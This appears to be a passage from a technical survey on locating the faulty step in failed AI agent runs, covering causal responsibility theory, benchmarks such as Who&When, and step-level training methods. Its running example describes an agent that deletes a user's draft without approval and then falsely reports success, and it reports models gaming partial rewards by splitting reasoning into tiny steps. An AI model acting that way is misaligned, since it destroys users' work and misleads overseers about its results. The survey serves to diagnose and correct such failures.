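In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern treat causation as a matter of degree. A cause has responsibility 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1. In the run with two deletions, each deletion has responsibility 1/2. In the original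 run, the misreading and the deletion each have responsibility 1, so the degrees need not add up to 1. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that this measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

*Causal Agent Replay* uses another measure, the Shapley value, for errors that interact. It is the improvement from correcting a step, averaged over every possible order of correcting the steps. It gives each of two errors 1/2 whether either alone was enough to cause the failure or both were needed, so unlike Chockler and Halpern's measure, it does not distinguish these cases.

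Blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the agent's expected responsibility, given the situations it considers possible before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and none of them knows which one has live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. If an agent believed there was a 5% chance that the old-looking file was a draft the user needed, its blame for destroying it would be 0.05. Chockler and Halpern add that in legal arguments, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know. By that standard, an agent that could easily have checked the date again would deserve more blame.

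Their definitions leave out intentions and the other actions that were available, which they consider necessary for a moral judgement.

### Omissions and norms

A failed run usually has far more causes than anyone would call faults. The draft would have survived if the user had not asked for more space, had saved the file elsewhere or had made a backup. It would also have survived if the agent had asked before deleting it, or if the operating system had blocked the deletion. Omissions are a particular problem because countless other actions that nobody took would also have saved the draft.

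People narrow the list by considering what was normal or expected. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argued that equations alone are not enough and added a ranking of how normal different situations are. In the version he later developed with Christopher Hitchcock, an alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what happened. If agents are supposed to ask before deleting files, asking would have been normal, so this agent's failure to ask counts as a cause. The operating system's failure to block the deletion does not count if operating systems do not normally block such deletions.

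Researchers who diagnose agents' failures build similar norms into their instructions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells the judging model to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still made an error. When several repairs would have worked, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favors the step that introduced the error over those that passed it on. *DoVer* (2025) describes a harder case, in which one agent fails to carry out another's instruction. The fault may lie in the receiving agent's abilities or in an unclear instruction, and deciding which depends on what each agent should have been able to do.

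One objection to Halpern's approach is that the answer depends on which variables the model includes. In the forest fire example, where lightning and a match are each sufficient to start the fire, adding variables that record how it started turns the two from parts of a cause into separate causes. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because including the mechanism shows that one cares about it. A reviewer using this approach therefore makes some of the judgement about fault while building the model. Halpern also says he knows no convincing way to prove a definition of causation "right", and that the most one can hope to show is that it is useful.

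The definition also needs normality to avoid some odd results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. If the poison is held fixed, the victim survives only because of the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern replies that an assassin who poisons coffee that has no antidote in it would contradict the story, so that alternative is too abnormal to count.

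### Agents that respond to what happens

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found a case that this reply does not solve. These processes are a standard model of several agents acting over time, each with a limited view of the situation. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine. If we hold the poison fixed in the wine, moving the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have responded to that move by poisoning the water. If we exclude the abnormal alternative, in which the poison and antidote end up in the same drink, nothing counts as a cause of death, not even the poisoning.

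The but-for test has a related problem with persistent agents. Suppose the agent deletes the draft at step 7, but would have deleted it at step 8 if it had still been there. Saving the draft requires changing both steps, so the but-for cause includes the agent's inaction at step 8, which happened only because the draft was already gone.

Triantafyllou and colleagues solve both problems. They count an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative version of events. If the draft had not been deleted at step 7, the agent would have seen at step 8 that it was still there, so its inaction at step 8 is a background condition and the deletion is the cause. They also require the cause and the background conditions together to be as small as possible. This excludes the bodyguard, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the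 victim.

The same idea leads to a new measure of responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the persistent agent would have responsibility 1/2, while one that would have deleted the draft only at step 7 would have responsibility 1. An agent could therefore reduce its responsibility by being more determined to do harm. The new measure assigns both agents responsibility 1.

The researchers compared the definitions in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, most 12-action games had at least 13 actual causes, since a cause can combine several actions. At least two of the 12 actions usually failed the information condition, and at least three failed it under the but-for test. Correcting the definitions changed the agents' responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

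These calculations assume a known causal model. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that when agents act partly at random, several models can fit their behaviour equally well but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. The search for causes can also be large, since any combination of steps might be the cause. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find causes before assigning responsibility.

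### Definitions of the decisive error

People who label agents' failures usually want to name a single step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, did this for a collection of failures called Who&When. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, with later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this definition makes the first mistake decisive even if it was harmless, because the adjustment also corrects all the others. *AgentRx* (2026) criticises a Who&When label that places the fault at step 3, where the agent failed to open some documents but then recovered. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also looks for the earliest correction that leads to success, but has the same agents continue after the correction.

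*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the step at fault as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows several steps to be at fault. Each must be an error given what came before, remain uncorrected and contribute to the failure. The paper does not require that correcting one step would save the run, because errors often combine and annotators usually cannot rerun the agent with a perfect replacement for the step.

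The step at fault in the disk-space run can depend on which of these definitions we use. Suppose the agent mistyped a folder's name at step 2 and corrected it at step 3. Suppose also that the draft was recoverable until the botched attempt at step 9 overwrote the last copy, and that the agent would have left the file alone if it had read the date correctly.

| Definition | Step at fault |
|---|---|
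| Earliest mistake whose correction gives success, with later steps corrected too | 2 |
| Earliest correction that gives success when the agent continues alone | 4 |
| Earliest step after which failure is inevitable | 9 |
| Errors that remain uncorrected and contribute to the failure | 4, 7 and 9, and 12 if the false report counted against the run |

None of these definitions singles out step 7, the unapproved deletion, which is probably what the user would complain about. The inevitability definition would single it out if there had been no copy to recover. Otherwise, choosing step 7 requires a norm, such as the rule that agents must ask before deleting a user's work.

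Inevitability is also hard to apply when an agent answers questions instead of changing files. The agent could notice an early mistake at any time before it answers, so failure may not be inevitable until the last step. Chen and colleagues add a rule about roles. If one agent invents a fact and the agent assigned to check it misses the error, the fault lies with the checker. This is a norm about omissions, and it can shift blame away from the agent that made the error.

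Some papers combine or extend these definitions. *CORRECT* (2025) describes a decisive error as one that makes success impossible, then defines it formally as the earliest step whose correction would lead to success. In the table, the description fits step 9 and the formal definition fits step 4. When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the one that would reduce the failure most.

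Even with a shared definition, people find it difficult to choose the step at fault. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues' annotators initially had an agreement score of 0.72 on which part of the system was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement. An automated judge that picks step 4 may therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

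### Deleting steps from a successful run

Researchers can test the steps of a successful run without deciding what a correct replacement would be. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) delete a step and any later actions that become impossible without it, then replay the rest. If the task still succeeds, the deleted steps were redundant. If it fails, the researchers label the tested step necessary.

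One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control by text. The task is to put a clean knife on a side table, and the agent takes ten steps, numbered from 0.

| Step deleted | Later steps that become impossible | Does the task still succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0: go to drawer 1 | 1 (open it) | Yes |
| 2: go to drawer 2 | 3 (open it) | Yes |
| 4: go to the countertop | 5, 7, 9 | No |
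| 5: take the knife | 7, 9 | No |
| 6: go to the sink | 7 | No |
| 7: clean the knife | None | No |
| 8: go to the side table | 9 | No |
| 9: put the knife on the side table | None | No |

Steps 0 to 3 are therefore redundant but not necessarily mistakes, since the agent may have had no way of knowing that the drawers held no knife.

Testing steps one at a time can go wrong when an agent makes a detour. Suppose it opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the task fail, although the whole detour was unnecessary. Wen and colleagues reduce this problem by testing steps in order and leaving out those already found redundant.

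The test works for successful runs because deleting a step can turn success into failure. A failed household task has usually failed because the agent never did something necessary, and deleting other steps can't supply the missing action. The replay then fails whichever step is deleted, so the test can't distinguish between the steps. Wen and colleagues instead train a small model on the labels from successful runs and use it to look for the first error in failed runs.

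The disk-space run is different because the agent did something harmful. Removing step 7 and replaying the other actions would leave the draft intact, so an engineer could use this test to identify the deletion, but not to assess the misreading at step 4. Looking at a date changes nothing on the disk, and a replay would delete the draft at step 7 whether or not the agent had looked. Wen and colleagues label all such information-gathering steps necessary by default. To find out whether the misreading mattered, the engineer would have to show the agent the correct date and let it decide again.

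## How well can automated judges find the faulty step?

Finding the faulty step by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues built their Who&When benchmark from 184 logs of failed runs by 127 systems in which several AI agents work together on real-world questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log. To decide whether a browsing agent had missed a fact, for example, they had to visit the same web pages and look for the fact themselves. Each expert labelled a third of the logs and flagged the doubtful cases, which all three discussed until they agreed. They then checked one another's labels.

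An automated judge is a language model that reads the log and names the agent and the step at fault. Zhang and colleagues tried showing the model the whole log, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. In May 2025 the best results were naming the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On the 58 logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose runs can last 130 steps, no method found the step more than 8.8% of the time. Later judges do much better.

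### Results in late 2026

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five recent commercial models directly. The table shows how often, in percent, each model identified the exact faulty step. The short logs have at most ten steps, and the long ones come from Magentic-One.

| Model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
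| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9 | 28.6 |

The percentages imply a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. A single long log therefore changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points, so the ranking on long logs is weak evidence of which model is better. But all five models missed the faulty step in roughly half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

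More elaborate prompting helps. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model work out which steps used the results of which earlier steps, list suspicious steps, and trace each problem's causes and effects before choosing the faulty step. In one log, an agent retrieves a ranking of films at step 12, another overlooks an entry in it at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 is five films instead of six. The method selects step 16, as the annotators did.

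With the model GLM-5.2, this method found the exact faulty step in 52.7% of all 184 logs, 9 percentage points more than the best of seven rival methods. On logs of 33 steps or more, it found the exact step in only 17.2%. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it found the exact step in 17.9% of logs but came within three steps in 68.5%, close to the full method's 71.7%. A simple judge can therefore often direct a person to the right part of a long log. This is less useful in a ten-step log, where a margin of three steps covers most of the run.

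Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in each step of the text runs. It found 90.9% of the planted errors. When they trained and tested it on natural failures from TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, it found 27.1%. A general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters and no such training found 23.9%, or seven fewer of the 218 failures.

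The classifier had far fewer natural failures to learn from, which explains some of the drop. But planted errors may also be easier to recognise. The classifier still found 86.8% of them after the researchers had masked the content words, so it may have relied on traces in the wording or format that natural errors lack. It also struggled with unfamiliar systems. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent frameworks it had not seen in training, it found the error in 49.0% of runs, while always naming the last step was right in 49.4%. (It did beat that rule, by 55.0% to 29.1%, when each framework counted equally.)

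### Why judges blame later steps

An early error can make later steps look worse than the error itself. In the disk-space run, misreading a date at step 4 looks like ordinary work, while the failed restoration at step 9 fills the log with error messages. A judge that rates each step separately will tend to choose step 9. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this problem downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In one of their examples, an agent submits code that tries to loop through a nonexistent list of search results, and the code crashes at the next step. When the steps were rated separately, the crash report was chosen as the faulty step.

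Simply preferring earlier steps lowers accuracy. When the researchers chose the earliest of the five most suspicious steps, accuracy on short Who&When logs fell from 39.2% to 21.2%. *TRAJDEBUG* explains that wasting part of the budget early on accounts for a later failure only if the waste kept the agent from avoiding that failure, so a judge has to know which earlier steps the later ones depended on.

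SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, looks for the faulty step using a language model's internal representations. It starts with failed runs whose faulty steps are unmarked. An open model represents each step as a list of numbers. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the main patterns in these numbers largely describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects some of these patterns and gives a step a higher score the less it matches them.

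SOAP then passes suspicion back to earlier steps. It uses the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model draws on each earlier part of a text while processing a later part. The final score of step i is

Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the step's own score, and Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each depends on step i. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps' scores affect the suspicion assigned to step i.

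Suppose γ is 0.6 and only the four notable steps of the disk-space run matter. Step 7 draws entirely on step 4. Step 9 draws 80% on step 7 and 20% on step 4, and step 12 draws 80% on step 9 and 20% on step 7. With invented scores for the steps, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Own score | Weighted average of later scores | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: misreads the date | 1 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
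| 7: deletes the draft | 5 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| 9: fails to restore it | 6 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| 12: reports success | 2 | None | 2.0 |

The blame moves from the failed restoration to the deletion. The misreading also becomes more suspect, but its own score is too low to rank first.

The researchers compared SOAP with prompted judges and two trained methods. The strongest prompted method was usually ErrorProbe, in which a model investigates possible errors in several stages before deciding. Of the trained methods, *StepFinder* (2026) learns from failed runs with the faulty step labelled, and Yeh and colleagues' method learns only from successful runs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method found the exact faulty step without being given the correct answer to the task. CORRECT-Error is a collection of 2,226 failed runs, mostly on question-answering tasks.

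| Method and model | Who&When, short | Who&When, long | CORRECT-Error | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | 61.8 | 35.7 | 23.2 |
| SOAP, DeepSeek-8B | 45.5 | 28.7 | 64.7 | 42.6 | 30.4 |
| ErrorProbe, GPT-4o | 38.6 | 21.8 | 59.5 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ErrorProbe, GPT-5 | 49.2 | 16.1 | Not tested | 26.4 | 20.3 |
| *StepFinder*, Qwen3.5-9B | 15.9 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
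| Yeh and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7 | 10.1 | 56.5 | 15.4 | 18.8 |

In the last column, ErrorProbe with GPT-4o scores 28.3%, above SOAP with Qwen at 23.2% but below SOAP with DeepSeek. GPT-5 is slightly ahead on the short Who&When logs. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues prompted directly also match or exceed SOAP on Who&When in several cases, though on a different selection of logs. SOAP's clearest advantage is therefore that it gets these results in under a second per log, using models small enough for engineers to run themselves.

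The evidence for passing suspicion back is uneven. With Qwen, this stage raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short Who&When logs, but by at most 2.3 points on the other four sets. Deng and colleagues provide separate support, finding that accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when the model making the final choice saw the same candidate steps without the links between errors and their effects.

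SOAP also uses some step labels. The researchers chose γ and other settings using labelled runs, a fifth of each set. But a classifier trained directly on those labels found the faulty step in only 20.7% of the long Who&When logs, compared with SOAP's 34.5%.

### What each method needs to know

A judge can also fail because the log omits what the agents saw. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues found that developers could not reliably identify the fault in at least 21% of its logs. Their TraceElephant benchmark, released in April 2026, contains 220 failures with full records of the agents' inputs, tool results and settings. It also includes the systems themselves, so researchers can rerun them.

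Chen and colleagues tested a judge that could search through these records and knew the right answer to each task:

| Information available | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The fuller record helps much more with identifying the step than the agent. For instance, a judge may need to see a message to tell whether an agent misread it or faithfully followed a wrong one. Letting the judge test a suspected step by rerunning the system from there raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Without the right answer to the task, the judge found 26.1% of the faulty steps from the record alone and 27.6% with reruns. SOAP used only the agents' outputs on this benchmark, so its scores do not show how well it could do with fuller records.

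Yeh and colleagues' method, from July 2026, needs no failed runs for training. They trained a small model on about 100 successful runs by a tool-using agent to predict how a language model's internal state normally changes from step to step. In a failed run, the method flags steps where the actual state is far from the prediction. They tested it on 88 failed runs from the same source, in which they had labelled every step that contributed to the failure. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged steps that were faulty with the share of faulty steps that were flagged, was 0.44, compared with 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for GPT-5. But Isolation Forest, a standard technique for finding unusual data points, scored 0.41 even though it treats each step separately, so modelling the sequence added little by this measure.

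On Who&When, the method's three most suspicious steps included the labelled one in 45% of logs. It was much less accurate when it had to name a single step, as the comparison with SOAP showed. When it missed the original error, it often marked the step where an agent stated the problem openly, which is another form of late blame.

The methods therefore suit engineers with different resources:

| Method | Needed in advance | Needed for each failed run |
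|---|---|---|
| Directly prompted judge | Nothing | A strong language model |
| *DeFA* | Nothing | About nine calls to a strong model |
| *StepFinder* | Thousands of failed runs with the faulty step labelled | A small open model |
| SOAP | A few dozen failed runs, some with labels for choosing settings | A small open model |
| Yeh and colleagues | About 100 runs known to be successful | An open model |
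| Judge with reruns | A system that can restart from a chosen step | Several reruns |

*StepFinder* obtained its 4,168 labelled runs by having a language model write failed runs and mark the faulty step in each. This avoids human labelling, but the classifier learns from invented failures, which may be one reason it does poorly on real ones.

Some models' internal activity also contains more information about the fault than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out the faulty step from the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier was right in 47.6% of the short Who&When logs, while the best of three ways of prompting the same model was right in 14.3%. But the classifier had learned from labelled steps and the prompted model had not, so some of the difference may come from learning which steps annotators tend to choose.

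### What a score can mean

A high score can reflect where people placed the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. Many of these agents fail by giving up and handing the customer to a person. No single action ruins such a run, so the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up. On three sets of these failures, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time.

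Only 66 of 596 failed runs had a real point of no return, based on checking after each of the agent's actions whether the correct actions could still complete the task. On failures with such a point, always naming the last step as the faulty one did little better than chance.

The definition of fault also affected the judges' accuracy. A judge using Mistral-24B named the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline failures. After the researchers told it that the label marked the point of giving up, it named the step in 85%, so much of its original error had come from using a different definition. GPT-4o had the same difficulty. It tended to blame an early cause when the labelled step was late, so judges do not always err towards later steps.

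Disagreement among annotators also limits how well a judge can score. If two experts choose the same step in 80% of runs, a judge that copies one of them perfectly will score 80% against the other. Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.64, but this figure corrects for chance, so it does not translate directly into a maximum accuracy. The annotators settled on a single label for each run through discussion, but their other choices were not necessarily wrong. In TRAIL, a collection where annotators mark every error they find, Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one error in 81% of 143 runs, with an average of four. A judge that names one of the other errors may be giving useful information and still score zero.

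Some benchmarks require less exact agreement. According to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), MP-Bench accepts several plausible faulty steps. In AgentProcessBench, people label every step correct, neutral or incorrect, and *CatchBench* (2026) reports that they agreed 89.1% of the time over 8,509 steps. That figure includes many routine steps and can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' score. Still, it suggests that people agree more easily on whether a step is wrong than on which wrong step is to blame.

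## How much does marking the offending step help?

A judge that often picks the wrong step could still improve training, because the usual alternative is to penalize every step of a failed run. Researchers have tested this by training models with and without marks on individual steps. In mathematics, the marks bring small but fairly consistent gains. The gains for agents look larger, but few of those comparisons change only the marks.

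### Step labels for reward models

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. The model learned from a verdict on each whole solution under outcome supervision, and from people's labels on individual steps under process supervision. The labels stopped at the first mistake, which made the comparison fairer because they added only the location of that mistake to the verdict.

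Each reward model then picked the best of many solutions that another model had written. The one trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH set and clearly outperformed the one trained on outcomes. But their training sets were very different, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every size of training set, from one solution per problem to 200. They did better even when the labels for whole solutions came from the same labelling model, which could reject a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

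Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from another solution labeled wrong. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found hardly any difference between the two methods on grade-school problems, possibly because they used far fewer labels. The size of the gap also depends on how well the learner uses verdicts. Jia and colleagues' later multiple-instance method recovered most of the benefit of step labels from accurate verdicts alone.

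### Comparing two actions from the same point

Engineers can also use marked steps to train the model that does the work. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training minimizes

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

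Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. σ converts any number into a probability, and β controls how close the model must stay to the copy. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the copy, or the rejected one less likely.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains where the formula comes from. If a model maximizes reward while staying close to the copy, the reward for a response equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's, so the loss needs only the two ratios.

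The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps. If the rejected response is the whole disk-space run, training therefore pushes down all twelve steps. The per-step version compares two actions, a⁺ and a⁻, from the same situation s:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)] − β log [π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s)] )

For the deletion, s contains the user's request and the first six steps, a⁻ is deleting the draft, and a⁺ is asking about it. Both sides of the comparison share the first six steps, so their terms cancel. Steps 8 to 12 are not in the pair. Step-DPO, as described in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), makes this comparison at the first incorrect step of a mathematical solution.

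Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measured how much the choice of pairs matters. They had larger models write mathematics problems with solutions and collected a smaller model's wrong answers to the same problems. To find the critical step in a wrong answer, they had the smaller model finish the solution several times from each point and estimated its chance of success. They cut the answer off at the first step where this chance was lowest and paired what remained with a correct answer.

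Training on these per-step pairs helped as much as training on eight times as many problems with correct solutions alone. Training on the small model's own correct answers helped only as much as doubling the number of problems. Pairs of whole correct and incorrect answers brought no improvement over training on the original solutions, even after the researchers adjusted β. The per-step pairs raised the model's chance of success at every step, while the whole-answer pairs raised it only at irrelevant steps.

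The eightfold figure covers the number of problems but not the computation, which includes many extra completions to find the critical steps. The two responses in each pair also did not necessarily share their earlier steps, because the correct one was a complete solution that might begin differently. Setlur and colleagues proved that per-step DPO is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage, but the proof requires both responses to share their earlier steps. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for cutting a wrong answer at the critical step than for the exact loss above. *GPO* (2025) also concentrates DPO on critical steps and scored higher than ordinary DPO on all seven of its measures, by about 1 to 7 points.

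Correct answers can contain bad steps too. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, a girl is saving for a $100 wallet, and the model calculates 100 × 2 = 200, never uses the result, and still reaches the right answer. Adding pairs that marked such steps further reduced errors on MATH.

### Penalizing from the first mistake

*CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses marked mistakes to change the penalties in GRPO. A second model, the teacher, first solves the problem. If an automatic check confirms its answer, the teacher reads each failed attempt and marks the first mistake. If its answer is wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO for that problem.

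Let A₊ be the advantage that GRPO gives to successful attempts and A₋ the advantage it gives to failed ones. The new method, Cliff, gives each token

- A₊ − b in a successful attempt,
- −b before the first mistake in a failed attempt,
- A₋ − b from the first mistake onwards.

The offset b makes the advantages of all the tokens in the group add up to zero. Suppose that one of four attempts to free disk space succeeds, that each has twelve steps of equal length, and that every failed attempt first goes wrong by misreading a date at step 4. Then b is 0.11:

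| Steps | GRPO | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| All steps of the successful attempt | +1.73 | +1.62 |
| Steps 1 to 3 of a failed attempt | −0.58 | −0.11 |
| Steps 4 to 12 of a failed attempt | −0.58 | −0.69 |

The sound steps before the mistake still get a small penalty, less than a fifth of what they get under GRPO. The attempt to restore the draft at step 9 gets a slightly larger penalty because it comes after the mistake.

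Han and colleagues reason that once a solution rests on a false statement, judging the later steps adds little. This reasoning suits mathematics better than computer tasks. In an example from *SOD* (2026), an agent's code fails three times in a row because of bad indentation, then the agent rewrites it from scratch and succeeds. If that run had failed later for another reason, Cliff would have penalized the successful rewrite along with the errors. *Distill Until Divergence* (2026) partly avoids this problem by looking for an error from which the agent never recovers. It treats that turn as the one to avoid and applies only ordinary GRPO to later turns.

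To test the teachers, Han and colleagues had experts mark the first mistake in 50 wrong solutions, and added 50 correct ones. They gave each teacher either a correct or an incorrect reference solution. Distances in the table are measured in sentences from the experts' mark.

| Teacher | Distance, correct reference | Distance, wrong reference | Right about the solution, correct reference | Right about the solution, wrong reference |
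|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model (unnamed) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 92% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 4.7 | 91% | 60% |
| Gemma3-27B | 3.8 | 5.6 | 93% | 51% |

A wrong reference moved the marks further from the experts', but it damaged the verdicts more. Half of the solutions were correct, so Gemma's 51% is no better than guessing. This is why Cliff uses a teacher's marks only on problems that the teacher has solved.

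The researchers trained two small models with each of the three teachers in both mathematics and programming, for a total of twelve settings. Cliff beat GRPO in all of them, by an average of 2.1 percentage points, or 7% in relative terms. Some of that gain came from having a teacher at all, because a teacher can also reject solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When GRPO used the same teacher's verdicts without the marks, Cliff's average lead was 1.4 points. The lead was 2.1 points in mathematics and under 1 point in programming, where one of the six settings was a tie. This is one of the cleanest measurements of what a mark adds to a verdict, and the effect is small.

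Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, had reported similar gains in January, eight months before Cliff. They looked at 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one sound step. On average, 34% of the steps came before the first error. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed all 32 of its attempts but succeeded at least once when it restarted from the sound part of one of them. (It had 32 more tries from each starting point, so luck may explain some of these successes.)

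Their method uses a small process reward model and treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. It gives the steps before the error half the reward of a correct solution. For comparison, the researchers tried mixing the average step score into a single reward for the whole solution. The table shows average percentage accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | GRPO | Average step score in the reward | Reward up to the first error |
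|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Step scores made results worse when they only changed the reward for the whole solution, because every step then shared the same advantage again. The method also learns from problems on which every attempt fails, while GRPO and Cliff learn nothing from them.

Models could exploit rewards for the sound steps. In Liu and colleagues' first version, the model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error and so earned more reward. They fixed this by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error. Han and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave the sound part of a failed attempt the full advantage of a success. The average answer grew from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens, and accuracy in mathematics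 fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. They therefore gave that part a smaller penalty instead of a reward.

### Testing a replacement for an agent's action

If engineers can restart an agent's run from a suspected step, they can test that step more directly. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, start from an agent's failed runs. At each step, a stronger model proposes five other actions, and a judge scores them along with the agent's own. If the agent's action scores badly and an alternative scores well, the researchers substitute the alternative and let the agent finish the task alone. They keep the step only if the new run succeeds. The successful alternative and the original action then form a DPO pair for that step.

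They trained an agent with 8 billion parameters and tested it on 103 research questions from a benchmark called GAIA and on 100 web-search tasks. The results in percent were:

| Further training | GAIA | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| Pairs of whole runs | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Pairs at every step, chosen by the judge's scores | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| Pairs at steps where the alternative led to success | 49.5 | 29.0 |

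Checking the alternatives matters as much as locating the step. When Li and colleagues kept the judge's candidate steps but skipped the reruns, they had six times as many pairs, but the GAIA score was only 43.6%. Using reruns without the judge gave a score of 48.5%, a difference of one question from the full method.

The comparison with whole runs is less clean because it pairs a stronger model's successes with the agent's failures, which differ in style and ability as well as in where the agent went wrong. Successful reruns can also be lucky, and a better action may rescue a run at a point where the agent had done nothing wrong. The method finds places where a different action would have helped, which is useful for training even when the original action was not a fault.

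### An agent that diagnoses its own failures

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids reruns by training the agent to find its own errors. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first reads the agent's runs and records the type of each error, the step, and an exact quotation from that step. Software discards any record whose quotation does not match, which removed 4.6% of them. The agent learns to write such records itself, and then diagnoses each run after finishing it.

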